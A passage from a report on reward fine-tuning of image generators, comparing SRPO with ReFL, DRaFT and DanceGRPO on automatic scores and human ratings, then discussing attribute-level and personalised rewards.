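| None | 0.289 | 1.12 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
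| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.20 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.18 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.22 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.12 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The three standard methods raised both automatic scores, but people rated their pictures no better overall than the untrained generator's. SRPO left those scores almost unchanged but received far more "excellent" ratings, so a developer who selected the model by HPSv2.1 would have rejected the version people liked most.

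The relative reward seems to account for most of the gain. SRPO also includes a technique for training on the early steps of image generation, but without the relative reward, that technique got only 3.9% "excellent" ratings overall. The comparison favours SRPO on realism, since the added phrase specified realism and the other methods had no such instruction. Experts working with the researchers also trained the annotators, so an independent panel would be a useful check.

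SRPO is one form of attribute-level reward, because a developer can choose the words for the quality they want. Scorers such as MPS and VisionReward offer another, since they separate aesthetics or lighting from other qualities. Neither approach determines whose taste the reward should reflect. A reward fitted to each user could give one person dim, muted pictures and another bright ones. *Personalize at Test Time*, the study of 631 PickScore users described earlier, tested such rewards on choices between existing images. A noise search would suit personal rewards well, since it changes one person's picture without changing the shared generator. But a personal reward learned from a few dozen choices may be even easier to exploit than a general one, so the user would need to judge the optimised pictures too.
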